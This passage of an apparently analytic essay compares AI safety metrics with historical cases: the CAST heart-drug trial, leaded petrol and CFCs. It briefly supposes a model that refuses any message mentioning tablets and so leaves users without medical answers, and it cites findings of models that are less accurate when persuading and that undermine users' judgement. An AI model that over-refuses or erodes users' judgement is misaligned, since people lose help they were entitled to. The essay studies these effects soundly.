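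The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the drugs in such patients. All had survived a heart attack, had at least six early ventricular beats an hour on a portable recorder, and had a heart that pumped less strongly than normal. Before randomisation, each patient tried one or more of the drugs. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary by the trial's sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), patients could enter the randomised trial only if a drug cut their early beats by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Of the 2,309 patients who had started trying the drugs by March 1989, 1,727 met this requirement, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or a placebo.

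This design tested the surrogate under the most favorable conditions. A drug had already worked on the heartbeat of every patient in the trial, so a failure to respond could not explain a poor result.

The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989, after an average of ten months. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final count was slightly higher:

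| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, the cause of death the drugs were meant to prevent. Non-fatal problems, including fainting and heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a safety review that left out deaths would have found little wrong. Doctors in ordinary practice were also unlikely to notice the extra deaths, because some patients die suddenly after a heart attack even without the drugs.

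The trial continued with moricizine alone, and the researchers again stopped it early because of excess deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the excess appeared within the first two weeks of treatment.

Nobody established exactly how encainide and flecainide killed people, but the deaths show that the criterion failed, because patients whose readings had improved died more often than patients on placebo. The result does not show that the drugs are unsafe for everyone, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied it to heart conditions that CAST never tested. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents the philosopher Holman as a critic of the usual lesson, that doctors trusted a plausible mechanism too much. Holman blames much of the error on the drug industry's influence on the evidence.

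Other surrogate measures have also improved while patients did worse. In *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, DeMets describes a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride increased spinal bone density by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. Reviewers choose examples like this because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often surrogates fail.

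### Refusals, toxicity scores and accuracy

A drug trial takes a reading from each patient, but an AI safety score describes a whole model, so the criterion has to hold across models. Once we know a model's score, also knowing which model it is must not improve our prediction of how much harm its users suffered.

Refusal rate easily fails this test. Suppose one developer trains a model to recognise requests for dangerous instructions, and another trains a model to decline any message that mentions tablets. The two models may both refuse 95% of the prompts in an evaluation, but only the second leaves the pregnant woman on lisinopril without an answer. The method a developer uses to raise the refusal rate therefore affects users in ways the rate doesn't measure.

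Toxicity scores measure how insulting or hateful a text appears, usually with an automated classifier. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve actual harm. A courteous reply that gives the wrong drug dose has a very low toxicity score. The score is a much better surrogate when the harm is the insult itself, because there are few steps between the text and the damage.

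Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. It can rise without any change in what users get, for instance if the test questions were in the training data. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google staff, gives this as one reason why benchmarks are a necessary starting point but cannot validate real-world performance. Even without this problem, a benchmark score doesn't measure what users type or what they do with the reply, and several trials have now measured how much difference these make.

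### Good models, unimproved users

The most direct test is a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine.

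When given the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

When tested alone, the model was given the whole scenario. Participants had to decide which details to type, and often left some out. They also missed relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. Neither problem can appear in a test where a model is given a complete question and a grader reads the complete answer. Simulated patients did not predict the result either, which is a warning for developers who use them in place of people.

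The illnesses were imaginary and the models were from 2024, and a newer model may be better at asking for missing details. The participants' choices were also only a surrogate for what happens to sick people.

A trial in Kenya came closer to measuring actual harm. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the care there, to use the medical records system with or without advice from a language model. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. ReachMD, a medical education site, reports that the model improved record-keeping and treatment planning but made no measurable difference to treatment failure. If the trial had measured only the quality of the plans, it would have counted as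 a success for the model. But two weeks is short, and many patients at such clinics recover regardless of the plan, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of judging a model's advice to health workers. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from the model. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But physicians at the clinics, who had examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Neither group of physicians knew which plans the model had influenced. Evidently, a plan can read better without suiting the patient better, which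 is a problem for any evaluation that consists of experts reading text.

Sometimes a model's ability does carry over to the people using it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those who didn't. Results for qualified doctors vary. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, whose median scores were 76% with a model and 74% without, even though the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did improve with AI help. Students and doctors probably know better than the public which details to give a model, but that can't fully explain the gains, since the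 physicians in the 2024 trial improved so little.

A surrogate can also exaggerate danger. Developers worry that models will help untrained people make biological weapons, and models do very well on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial. It randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants tried tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

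That comparison is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in all, and the confidence interval for the relative chance of success ran from 0.24 to 2.62. People with models tended to get further through the steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though it was still plausible that they had no effect. The trial is therefore weak evidence that such help is harmless, and it provides little evidence about newer models. It is better evidence that a written test cannot measure how much help people get in the lab.

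### The case for using surrogates anyway

Waiting for outcomes can also cause harm. If a drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year and a survival trial takes three years, up to 6,000 people may die while regulators wait. This is why the FDA has accelerated approval, which lets companies sell drugs for serious illnesses based on a promising surrogate. In *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process*, Fleming accepts the aim but wants evaluation to be "reliable as well as timely".

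Sceptics of surrogates can be too cautious. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets cited protease inhibitors, then new HIV drugs, as an example of how a surrogate might overstate a benefit, because the drugs lowered the amount of virus in the blood only briefly. Doctors soon combined them with other drugs, the effect lasted, and deaths from AIDS in the United States fell steeply.

Cholesterol has a more mixed record. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, these treatments cut cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality was 1% higher. A later Scandinavian trial found that simvastatin, a statin, cut cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%. Lower cholesterol accompanied lower overall mortality with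 simvastatin but not with the earlier treatments as a group, so a surrogate needs to be validated for each class of treatment.

Speed matters even more for AI than for drugs, because a developer may replace a model before a year-long trial of it ends. Some tests also measure the harm almost directly. If a test shows that a model gives out private addresses, nobody needs to follow the victims to know that this is a fault. Fleming and DeMets themselves recommend surrogates for early screening, to decide which drugs deserve a large trial. Safety benchmarks can screen models in the same way, and a bad result can be reason enough to hold a model back, but a good result is not a substitute for a trial.

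### What it would take to validate one for AI

*The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* ranks the kinds of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a biologically plausible link to the outcome. A consistent association between surrogate and outcome in observational studies is stronger, and the strongest is a set of randomised trials in which changes in the surrogate are accompanied by matching changes in the outcome. Most AI safety scores have little support beyond plausibility.

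To get the strongest kind of evidence for a medical safety score, for example, a developer could randomly assign users to one of two versions of a chatbot, then compare the difference in the versions' scores with the difference in harm to their users. One comparison proves little, because the two differences might agree by chance. With twenty, the developer could estimate the relationship between score and harm from some of the comparisons and test whether it predicts the harm in the rest.

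If 2% of users come to harm with one version and 1.5% with the other, each comparison would need about 10,800 users per group, and twenty comparisons would need about 430,000 in total. That would be an enormous drug trial, but a large chatbot company could assign that many users to versions in a day. Finding out what happened to them is harder, because it requires consent and access to health records that hospitals and insurers hold separately. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues treat tracking health outcomes as a long-term ideal and mention privacy and scattered data among the obstacles.

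The result would also go out of date, because a score that predicted harm under one training method might not predict it under another. A new training method is more like a new class of drug than a new batch of an old one. Training a model to raise the score can further weaken the link between the score and harm, as happened with engagement on social media.

The mechanism behind CAST applies to AI evaluation when a score measures only the model's output and the harm depends on what people do next. The parallel is strongest for refusal rates and accuracy on medical questions, and weak where the output itself is the harm. The AI trials so far have had milder results than CAST. In most of them, good scores came with little or no benefit to users, whereas in CAST, patients with better readings died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. A developer who has measured only the score cannot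 tell which of these results to expect.

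## Small harm to everyone and no unexposed group: leaded petrol

CAST revealed the danger of the heart drugs it tested because about half of the patients took a placebo. Leaded petrol had no such unexposed group, because almost everyone in the United States breathed its exhaust for some fifty years. The harm to most of them was too small for a doctor to diagnose.

General Motors researchers found in 1921 that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, a fault in which the fuel ignites too early. The leaded fuel went on sale in February 1923. Workers at the plants that made the additive began to hallucinate, and at least 13 died, as Needleman (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925. By then it was clear that the concentrated additive was dangerous to make, but it was unclear whether the additive was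 dangerous to the public once diluted in petrol.

### What the studies of the 1920s measured

The first evidence came from a study in which the US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to exhaust for General Motors. Kovarik (2005) writes in *Ethyl* that the contract gave General Motors control over the release of the results. The Bureau reported in 1924 that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate. Needleman and Gee note in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that other critics thought the study had used too few animals for too short a time.

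The US Surgeon General then appointed a committee of seven experts, who decided to study people. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the 252 men they examined, most of them in the part of Ohio where the fuel had been in use longest:

| Group | Men | Exposure | Men with definite stippling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drove cars on ordinary petrol | 12% |
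| B | 77 | Drove cars on leaded petrol | 12% |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling station workers, ordinary petrol | 24% |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling station workers, leaded petrol | 46% |
| E | 61 | Factory workers exposed to lead dust | Over 90% |

*Stippling* means specks in the red blood cells, which can be a sign that the body has absorbed lead. The examiners also measured the lead in each man's faeces, tested the strength of his forearms and looked for symptoms of poisoning. One doctor took the work histories and gave each man a random number, so the other examiners did not know each man's group. Group E, who worked in lead dust, were included to check the methods. If the examiners had found nothing wrong with these men, a clean result for the drivers would have been little evidence that the drivers were unharmed.

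The investigators found definite symptoms in Group E but none among the 134 men in Groups B and D. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol showed more signs of absorbing lead than those who handled ordinary petrol, but they were not ill.

By the rule of three, finding no poisoning in 134 men is compatible with a rate of up to 2.2% among similar men. The choice of subjects and symptoms was a more serious limitation. All the subjects were adult men, and half of those exposed to leaded petrol had been exposed for less than about two years. The examiners looked for lead poisoning as doctors then knew it, and had no test that would have shown a small loss of intelligence.

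The Surgeon General's committee (1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use. It also acknowledged that its study was small and short, and warned that if the fuel became widely used, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us" and longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". (Kovarik, like Needleman and Gee, reverses the meaning by misquoting this as "of obvious character".) The committee urged the government to continue the research. According to Needleman and Gee, the Public Health Service never did, and industry funded all studies of the additive for the next forty years.

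### How much lead is normal?

The men in Group A had lead in their faeces even though there was none in their petrol. So did ten laboratory workers in Washington who had no known exposure to lead. The committee supposed that "normal" faeces might contain small amounts because of various accidental exposures.

Robert Kehoe, medical director of the company that sold the additive, examined workers at a plant in Dayton who did not handle it. He found lead in them too and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics replied that everyone at the plant was exposed. Kehoe then tested people in a farming village outside Mexico City and again found lead, but the villagers ate from pottery that contained it.

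In his lectures *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (Kehoe, 1961), Kehoe counted people as normal if they were not definitely ill and had no occupational or other specific exposure to lead. This is a reasonable way to find out what is usual, but if the whole population is contaminated, the contamination becomes part of the baseline. Kehoe was right that some lead occurs naturally in soil and water everywhere, but his own measurements suggested that the amount around people had risen. Soil from undisturbed land in Mexico contained 0.07 to 8 milligrams of lead per kilogram, and soil from urban Cincinnati contained 28 to 360. He attributed the difference to paint, metal waste, insecticides and car exhaust, among other things.

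The theory's other claims made it reassuring. In Kovarik's summary, they were that the body could cope with lead, that amounts below a threshold were harmless, and that the public's exposure was far below it. Kehoe also held that critics had to prove harm before anyone had to remove the lead.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, became interested in lead pollution while working out the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead, and found that his chemicals contained far more than they should, so he filtered the air in his laboratory and purified the water and chemicals. Kehoe and others had worked with contaminated air and equipment, which raised all their readings.

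Kehoe had measured the lead in living people. Patterson wanted to know how much their bodies would contain if nobody had ever mined it. He couldn't measure this directly, so he inferred it from the proportions of other metals, such as calcium and barium, in people and their surroundings. Caltech's 1965 account, *Lead*, gives his estimates. In an uncontaminated world, a person would absorb about 1 microgram of lead a day, almost all of it from food. A non-smoker in an American city absorbed about 31, including 10 from the air. The average person's body contained about 100 times the natural amount.

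Patterson and his colleagues also had evidence of where the lead came from. Lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same mix of isotopes, which differed from the mix in lead deposited on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

Later work has supported Patterson's main point, though estimates of the natural level vary. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts pre-industrial blood lead at 0.016 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL). In the late 1970s the median for American preschool children was 15 µg/dL, more than 900 times as high. Patterson argued that the usual level should be called "typical" rather than "normal", because a common level can still do harm.

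### Comparing exposed people with other exposed people

A harm looks smaller than it is when the comparison group was also exposed. Suppose that each µg/dL of lead in the blood lowers a child's IQ by 0.2 points. Children beside a busy road average 20 µg/dL and children in a quiet suburb average 17. The first group has lost 4 points and the second 3.4, so a study comparing them would find a difference of 0.6 points, or 15% of the harm to the first group. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the study would need about 9,800 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the comparison group had no lead in their blood, about 220 in each group would be enough.

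Bellinger and Bellinger (2006) describe a study published in 1972 that compared children whose blood lead averaged 58 µg/dL with "controls" who averaged 38, some as high as 55. Both groups had developmental problems to a similar extent. The study's author concluded that lead was not responsible and blamed poor parenting and deprivation. By 2006 standards, many of those controls would have been candidates for treatment to remove lead from their bodies.

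Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, had no unexposed group to study, so he compared the most exposed children with the least exposed. A blood test mostly shows recent exposure, but lead stays in teeth, so he collected the milk teeth that children shed at around six. Teachers in two Massachusetts towns helped him get teeth from more than 2,100 pupils, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

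The resulting study, *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead children did worse on tests of intelligence, speech processing and attention, and none of 39 other variables explained the differences. Needleman and Gee put the IQ gap at about 5 points. Teachers also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth had been analysed, and they reported problems such as distractibility more often in children with more lead in their teeth. The low-lead children had some lead too, so the study may have underestimated the full effect.

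The study was observational, and families with more lead in their homes may differ in ways that 39 variables do not capture. Rice (1990) reviewed the later research in *The Health Effects of Environmental Lead Exposure*. Many studies also found that children with more lead did worse, but some didn't, and statisticians disagreed about the right analysis. The timing of the measurement also mattered. In one study that followed children from birth, scores at nearly five were related to blood lead at two but not at the time of the test, so a single blood sample taken on the day of the test would have shown no effect.

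### What happened when the lead came out

The US began removing lead from petrol in the mid-1970s, partly for health reasons and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce other pollution. This gave researchers something closer to an experiment. In a national survey, average blood lead fell 37% between February 1976 and February 1980, from 15.8 to 10.0 µg/dL. The CDC, the US public health agency, found decreases in both sexes and in every race and age group, and ruled out sampling changes and laboratory error as the cause. The use of lead in petrol fell by half over roughly the same period.

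Petrol lead and blood lead could have fallen together for unrelated reasons, and food cans and paint were also sources of lead. But if petrol explains the whole drop and the relationship is linear, removing the remaining half of the lead in petrol would have lowered blood lead by another 5.8 µg/dL. Petrol would then have accounted for 11.6 of the original 15.8 µg/dL. That is probably an overestimate, but even half that amount would make petrol a major source.

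The fall also gave researchers less-exposed children to study. When nearly 90% of American preschoolers had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood, it was hard to tell whether 10 was harmful. Bellinger and Bellinger point out that restrictions on lead therefore sped up the discovery of its effects. In the 1960s, American health officials treated 60 µg/dL as too high for a child. They lowered that threshold to 40 in 1971, then in steps to 10 in 1991, and it is now 3.5.

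In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. The total is much less certain than it looks. There were no national surveys of blood lead before 1976, so the researchers used petrol consumption to infer the exposure of people born earlier. The estimated IQ loss per µg/dL of lead in blood comes from observational studies, and if it is a third too high, so is the total. Researchers also disagree about whether the first few µg/dL do more damage than later increases. Bellinger and Bellinger cite an estimate that reducing children's lead levels between 1976 and 1999 produced an economic benefit of $110 billion to $319 billion for each year's two-year-olds.

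### The arithmetic of a diffuse harm

A loss of two or three IQ points is about the size of the error in an IQ test, so no test of one child could reveal it. Lead in petrol caused a *diffuse harm*, one that is small for each person but large in total because it affects very many people.

Suppose that IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that everyone loses 3 points. A score of 70 used to be 2 standard deviations below the mean and is now 1.8 below it:

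- Before: P(IQ < 70) = P(Z < −2.0) = 2.3%
- After: P(IQ < 70) = P(Z < −1.8) = 3.6%

Among a million children, about 13,200 more now score below 70, a level at which many need special help at school. The share scoring above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.4%.

Of every 100 children who now score below 70, about 37 would have scored 70 or above without lead, but nobody can tell which ones. A doctor who sees one of them has no reason to suspect petrol, and a parent has no case to report. The mean score of a sample of 10,000 children is accurate to within about 0.3 points, which is precise enough to show the loss, but researchers need an unexposed group to know what the mean would have been without lead.

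### Skill, belief and reliance

AI could have diffuse effects too. People might lose skills, or never learn them, because they use AI instead. Their beliefs might shift a little towards views common in the most popular models' outputs. They might also come to rely on AI for judgements they would be better off making themselves.

The evidence is strongest for skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam, which they took without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52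 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

Experienced workers may be affected too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have become less attentive without its help, but this was not a randomised trial, and the patients in the two periods may have differed.

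These effects are not small, but they come from particular tasks and from periods ranging from a single session to a few months, so we can't infer from them whether a whole population is losing skill. Losing a skill also matters more in some cases than in others. A doctor who misses more growths when the system is down endangers patients, but someone who forgets how to do long division because a machine does it may lose nothing that matters.

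The largest experiment on how language models affect belief is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk to models about political issues. The conversations changed people's views, and over a third of the change remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the researchers had told the models to persuade, and most people don't use chatbots for that. Changes in belief also aren't always harmful. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, talking to a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months.

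The trial by Fang and colleagues linked heavier chatbot use to greater dependence but did not show which caused which. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An automated grader found a severe risk of undermining the user's own judgement in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and users tended to rate the riskier conversations highly. At that rate, 100 million conversations could include tens of thousands of severe cases. Because the analysis covered only what people and the model wrote, it could not show how those people would have managed without the model.

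This evidence is far weaker than what researchers now have on lead. It gives good reason to think that some uses of AI weaken some skills, but it doesn't establish a general decline in skill or a harmful shift in belief or reliance across the population.

### Why ratings and version tests would miss it

A student asks a chatbot for the next step in an equation and gets a correct, clear answer. Any competent rater would pass it. Any harm would come from the practice the student skipped, and it might take hundreds of such answers to matter. More or better raters would not detect it. Even a rater who read the student's whole history would see a growing number of requests, but not what the student could have done alone.

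Companies also test their products on users, often by randomly assigning each user to one of two versions. These tests can involve millions of people and detect very small differences, but both groups have the chatbot. If each version lowers users' test scores by 3 points, the difference between the groups is zero, however many users take part. Comparing one group of lead-exposed children with another is the same mistake.

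Comparing AI users with people who have chosen not to use it is not much better. The two groups are likely to differ in age, education and work. The non-users also still read text that AI helped to write, and may have teachers or doctors who use it. As use spreads, the remaining non-users become fewer and less like everyone else.

A randomised trial avoids the first problem, but not the second. Suppose researchers give one group free access to a chatbot and ask another to do without. The difference they observe will be roughly

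effect of using it × (share who use it in the first group − share who use it in the second)

If using the chatbot lowers a skill by 0.1 standard deviations, and 90% of the first group but nobody in the second uses it, the groups will differ by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting that difference takes about 1,900 people per group. If 60% of the second group use a chatbot anyway, the difference shrinks to 0.03 and the trial needs about 17,400 people per group. Indirect exposure, such as lessons that a teacher prepared with AI, reduces the difference further, and a larger trial would not correct for that.

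### Keeping a comparison group

People can still do without a chatbot, whereas the public in 1926 could not avoid lead from petrol, so researchers can create an unexposed group, or at least a less exposed one. The simplest way is to stagger a release. A school system that plans to introduce an AI tutor could choose half its schools at random to start this year and the rest to start in two years, then test pupils in all of them, without the tutor, before the second group starts. Randomising whole schools also reduces pupils' indirect exposure through classmates who use the tutor. Two years would not be enough to detect a harm that takes five years to appear, and pupils in the waiting schools may use other chatbots at home. But even comparing heavy use with light use is more informative than comparing two versions of the same tutor.

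For products already in general use, researchers could pay randomly chosen volunteers to give them up for a few months. This would measure the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. Lead's damage to children was largely irreversible, so removing it from petrol mainly helped those born later. Similarly, people who never learned to write an essay because they relied on a chatbot won't learn just by giving it up for a few months.

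School test scores, opinion surveys and writing samples from before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, can also partly substitute for Patterson's evidence from the distant past. They come from a population that had barely used chatbots, so they provide a baseline that later chatbot use can't alter. But schools were still recovering from the pandemic at the time, and researchers can't trace a fall in test scores to its source as they can trace lead by its isotopes.

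Measuring exposure to AI is harder still. A blood or tooth test measured the lead a child had absorbed from petrol, paint, food and water combined, without relying on anyone's memory, but there is no equivalent test for AI. Companies can count messages and minutes, but each has records only of its own product, and those records leave out the AI-written text that people read elsewhere. The amount of use is also a poor guide to the effect. In the Turkish trial, two groups of students had chatbots built on the same model for the same lessons, and only the group whose chatbot gave direct answers did worse in the exam.

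The problem of comparing exposed people with other exposed people therefore also applies to AI, and it already affects tests that compare one version with another. It matters for effects that build up over many conversations, and much less for an answer that injures someone directly. No one has shown that AI is doing diffuse harm on anything like the scale of leaded petrol. Finding out will be easier while schools and workplaces that have not adopted AI are still easy to find.

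## Harm outside what the test looked at: ozone-depleting chemicals

A comparison group is useful only if researchers measure the right thing in both groups. Suppose that in 1935 a city had given half its households refrigerators that ran on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the other half refrigerators that ran on sulphur dioxide. The trial would correctly have found fewer poisonings in the homes with CFCs. But it could not have detected the damage to the ozone layer, which came decades later and exposed both halves of the city to the same extra ultraviolet light.

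### Why CFCs passed

Refrigerators in the 1920s mostly used sulphur dioxide, ammonia or methyl chloride. All three are toxic, methyl chloride also burns, and leaks sometimes killed people. Working with colleagues, Thomas Midgley, who had led the General Motors research on leaded petrol, found a substitute, the gas now called CFC-12. In 1930 he demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by inhaling a lungful and breathing it out over a candle. The candle went out and Midgley was unhurt, showing that the gas was neither flammable nor very toxic.

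Both results were accurate. CFC-12 passed because it hardly reacts with anything, whether inhaled or exposed to a flame. For the same reason, almost nothing near the ground breaks it down once it leaks.

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, was the first to find out how long CFCs last. He had invented a detector that could pick out a few molecules of certain gases among a trillion molecules of air. In 1970 he found CFCs in the wind coming off the Atlantic in western Ireland. Christie (2001) writes in *Molina and Rowland* that the level rose as much as 20-fold when the wind blew from continental Europe. Lovelock suggested using CFCs to trace the movement of air.

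Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, a chapter of a school textbook, describes a 1971 meeting between Lovelock and Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at Du Pont, the largest producer. Lovelock had estimated how much CFC was in the world's air, and McCarthy estimated how much had escaped since production began. The two figures nearly matched, so nearly all the CFC that had ever escaped was still in the air.

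In a 1973 paper in *Nature*, Lovelock wrote that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard". He was right about breathing the air, since the concentrations were at most a few hundred parts per trillion.

### The chlorine reactions

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California at Irvine, heard about the conversation between Lovelock and McCarthy. He thought that sunlight must break CFCs up eventually, and suggested the problem to Mario Molina, who had just finished his doctorate. Molina confirmed that nothing much happens to CFCs in the lower atmosphere. They drift around until some of them reach the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone is. There they meet ultraviolet light that ozone would have absorbed before it reached the ground. For CFC-12, the reactions are:

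1. CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl
2. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In step 1 the light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC. In step 2 the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen. In step 3 one of the loose oxygen atoms that sunlight constantly produces in the stratosphere frees the chlorine to repeat step 2 with another ozone molecule.

Rowland and Molina at first thought the loss of ozone would be negligible, because so little CFC reached the stratosphere. They changed their minds when they saw that chlorine survives the reactions that destroy ozone. They calculated that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before it left the stratosphere. A kilogram of CFC-12 contains enough chlorine to destroy about 0.8 kilograms of ozone if each atom reacts once, and about 80 tonnes if each reacts 100,000 times.

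They published the theory in 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts, including among people who have never owned a refrigerator or a spray can. Manufacturers replied that there was no evidence of chlorine in the upper atmosphere and no known harm from CFCs. Both points were true at the time, and the companies helped pay for research that could settle the matter.

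Bills in Congress to ban CFCs in spray cans failed in 1975 for lack of direct evidence. A year later, the US National Academy of Sciences forecast that emissions at the 1973 level would eventually remove 6% to 7.5% of stratospheric ozone and increase the harmful ultraviolet light reaching the ground by 12% to 15%. Federal rules effectively banned CFCs in American spray cans from March 1978, but world demand recovered in the 1980s as manufacturers used CFCs in car air conditioners and to clean circuit boards.

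### The satellite readings over Antarctica

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who worked on the satellite data at NASA, recount in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that by the early 1980s scientists expected ozone to decline slowly. Models predicted that the total amount overhead would fall by about 1% a decade, averaged over the globe, and that the first signs would appear at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Scientists measure total ozone in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. A typical total is about 300 units, so the expected loss was about 3 units in ten years, which natural variation could easily hide.

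NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. To calculate the amount of ozone from this light, the software needed a starting assumption about how ozone varies with height. Its designers supplied 21 standard profiles, based largely on earlier measurements, with total ozone from 200 to 650 units. The calculation was unreliable for readings far outside that range, so the software flagged them.

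The team was running about nine months behind on data processing, so it did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984. (*What did NASA know?* by Gavin Schmidt, 2017, says August.) The software flagged a large share of the Antarctic readings as too low. The satellite was well past its one-year design life, so the team suspected a fault but soon ruled it out. They then checked the readings against those from the South Pole ground station, which they had long trusted. The station's readings were normal and about twice as high as the satellite's.

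The South Pole station's earlier readings were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, as they reported in 1986. Britain's Halley Bay station had also recorded low ozone, but its data were not in the international archive that NASA used. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings directly to NASA, and these agreed with the satellite. That December, the NASA team submitted a summary to a conference. Before the conference, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published the Halley Bay results in *Nature* in May 1985. In August NASA showed a map of ozone loss across the whole of Antarctica. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had already reported unusually low ozone over Antarctica's Syowa station in 1984, but few people noticed.

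NASA's software kept the low readings, and the team was investigating them in 1984. Many textbooks wrongly say that the software threw them away and that the agency went looking for them only after the British paper. Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in defending their own group, but the conference summary supports their account because it predates the British paper by five months.

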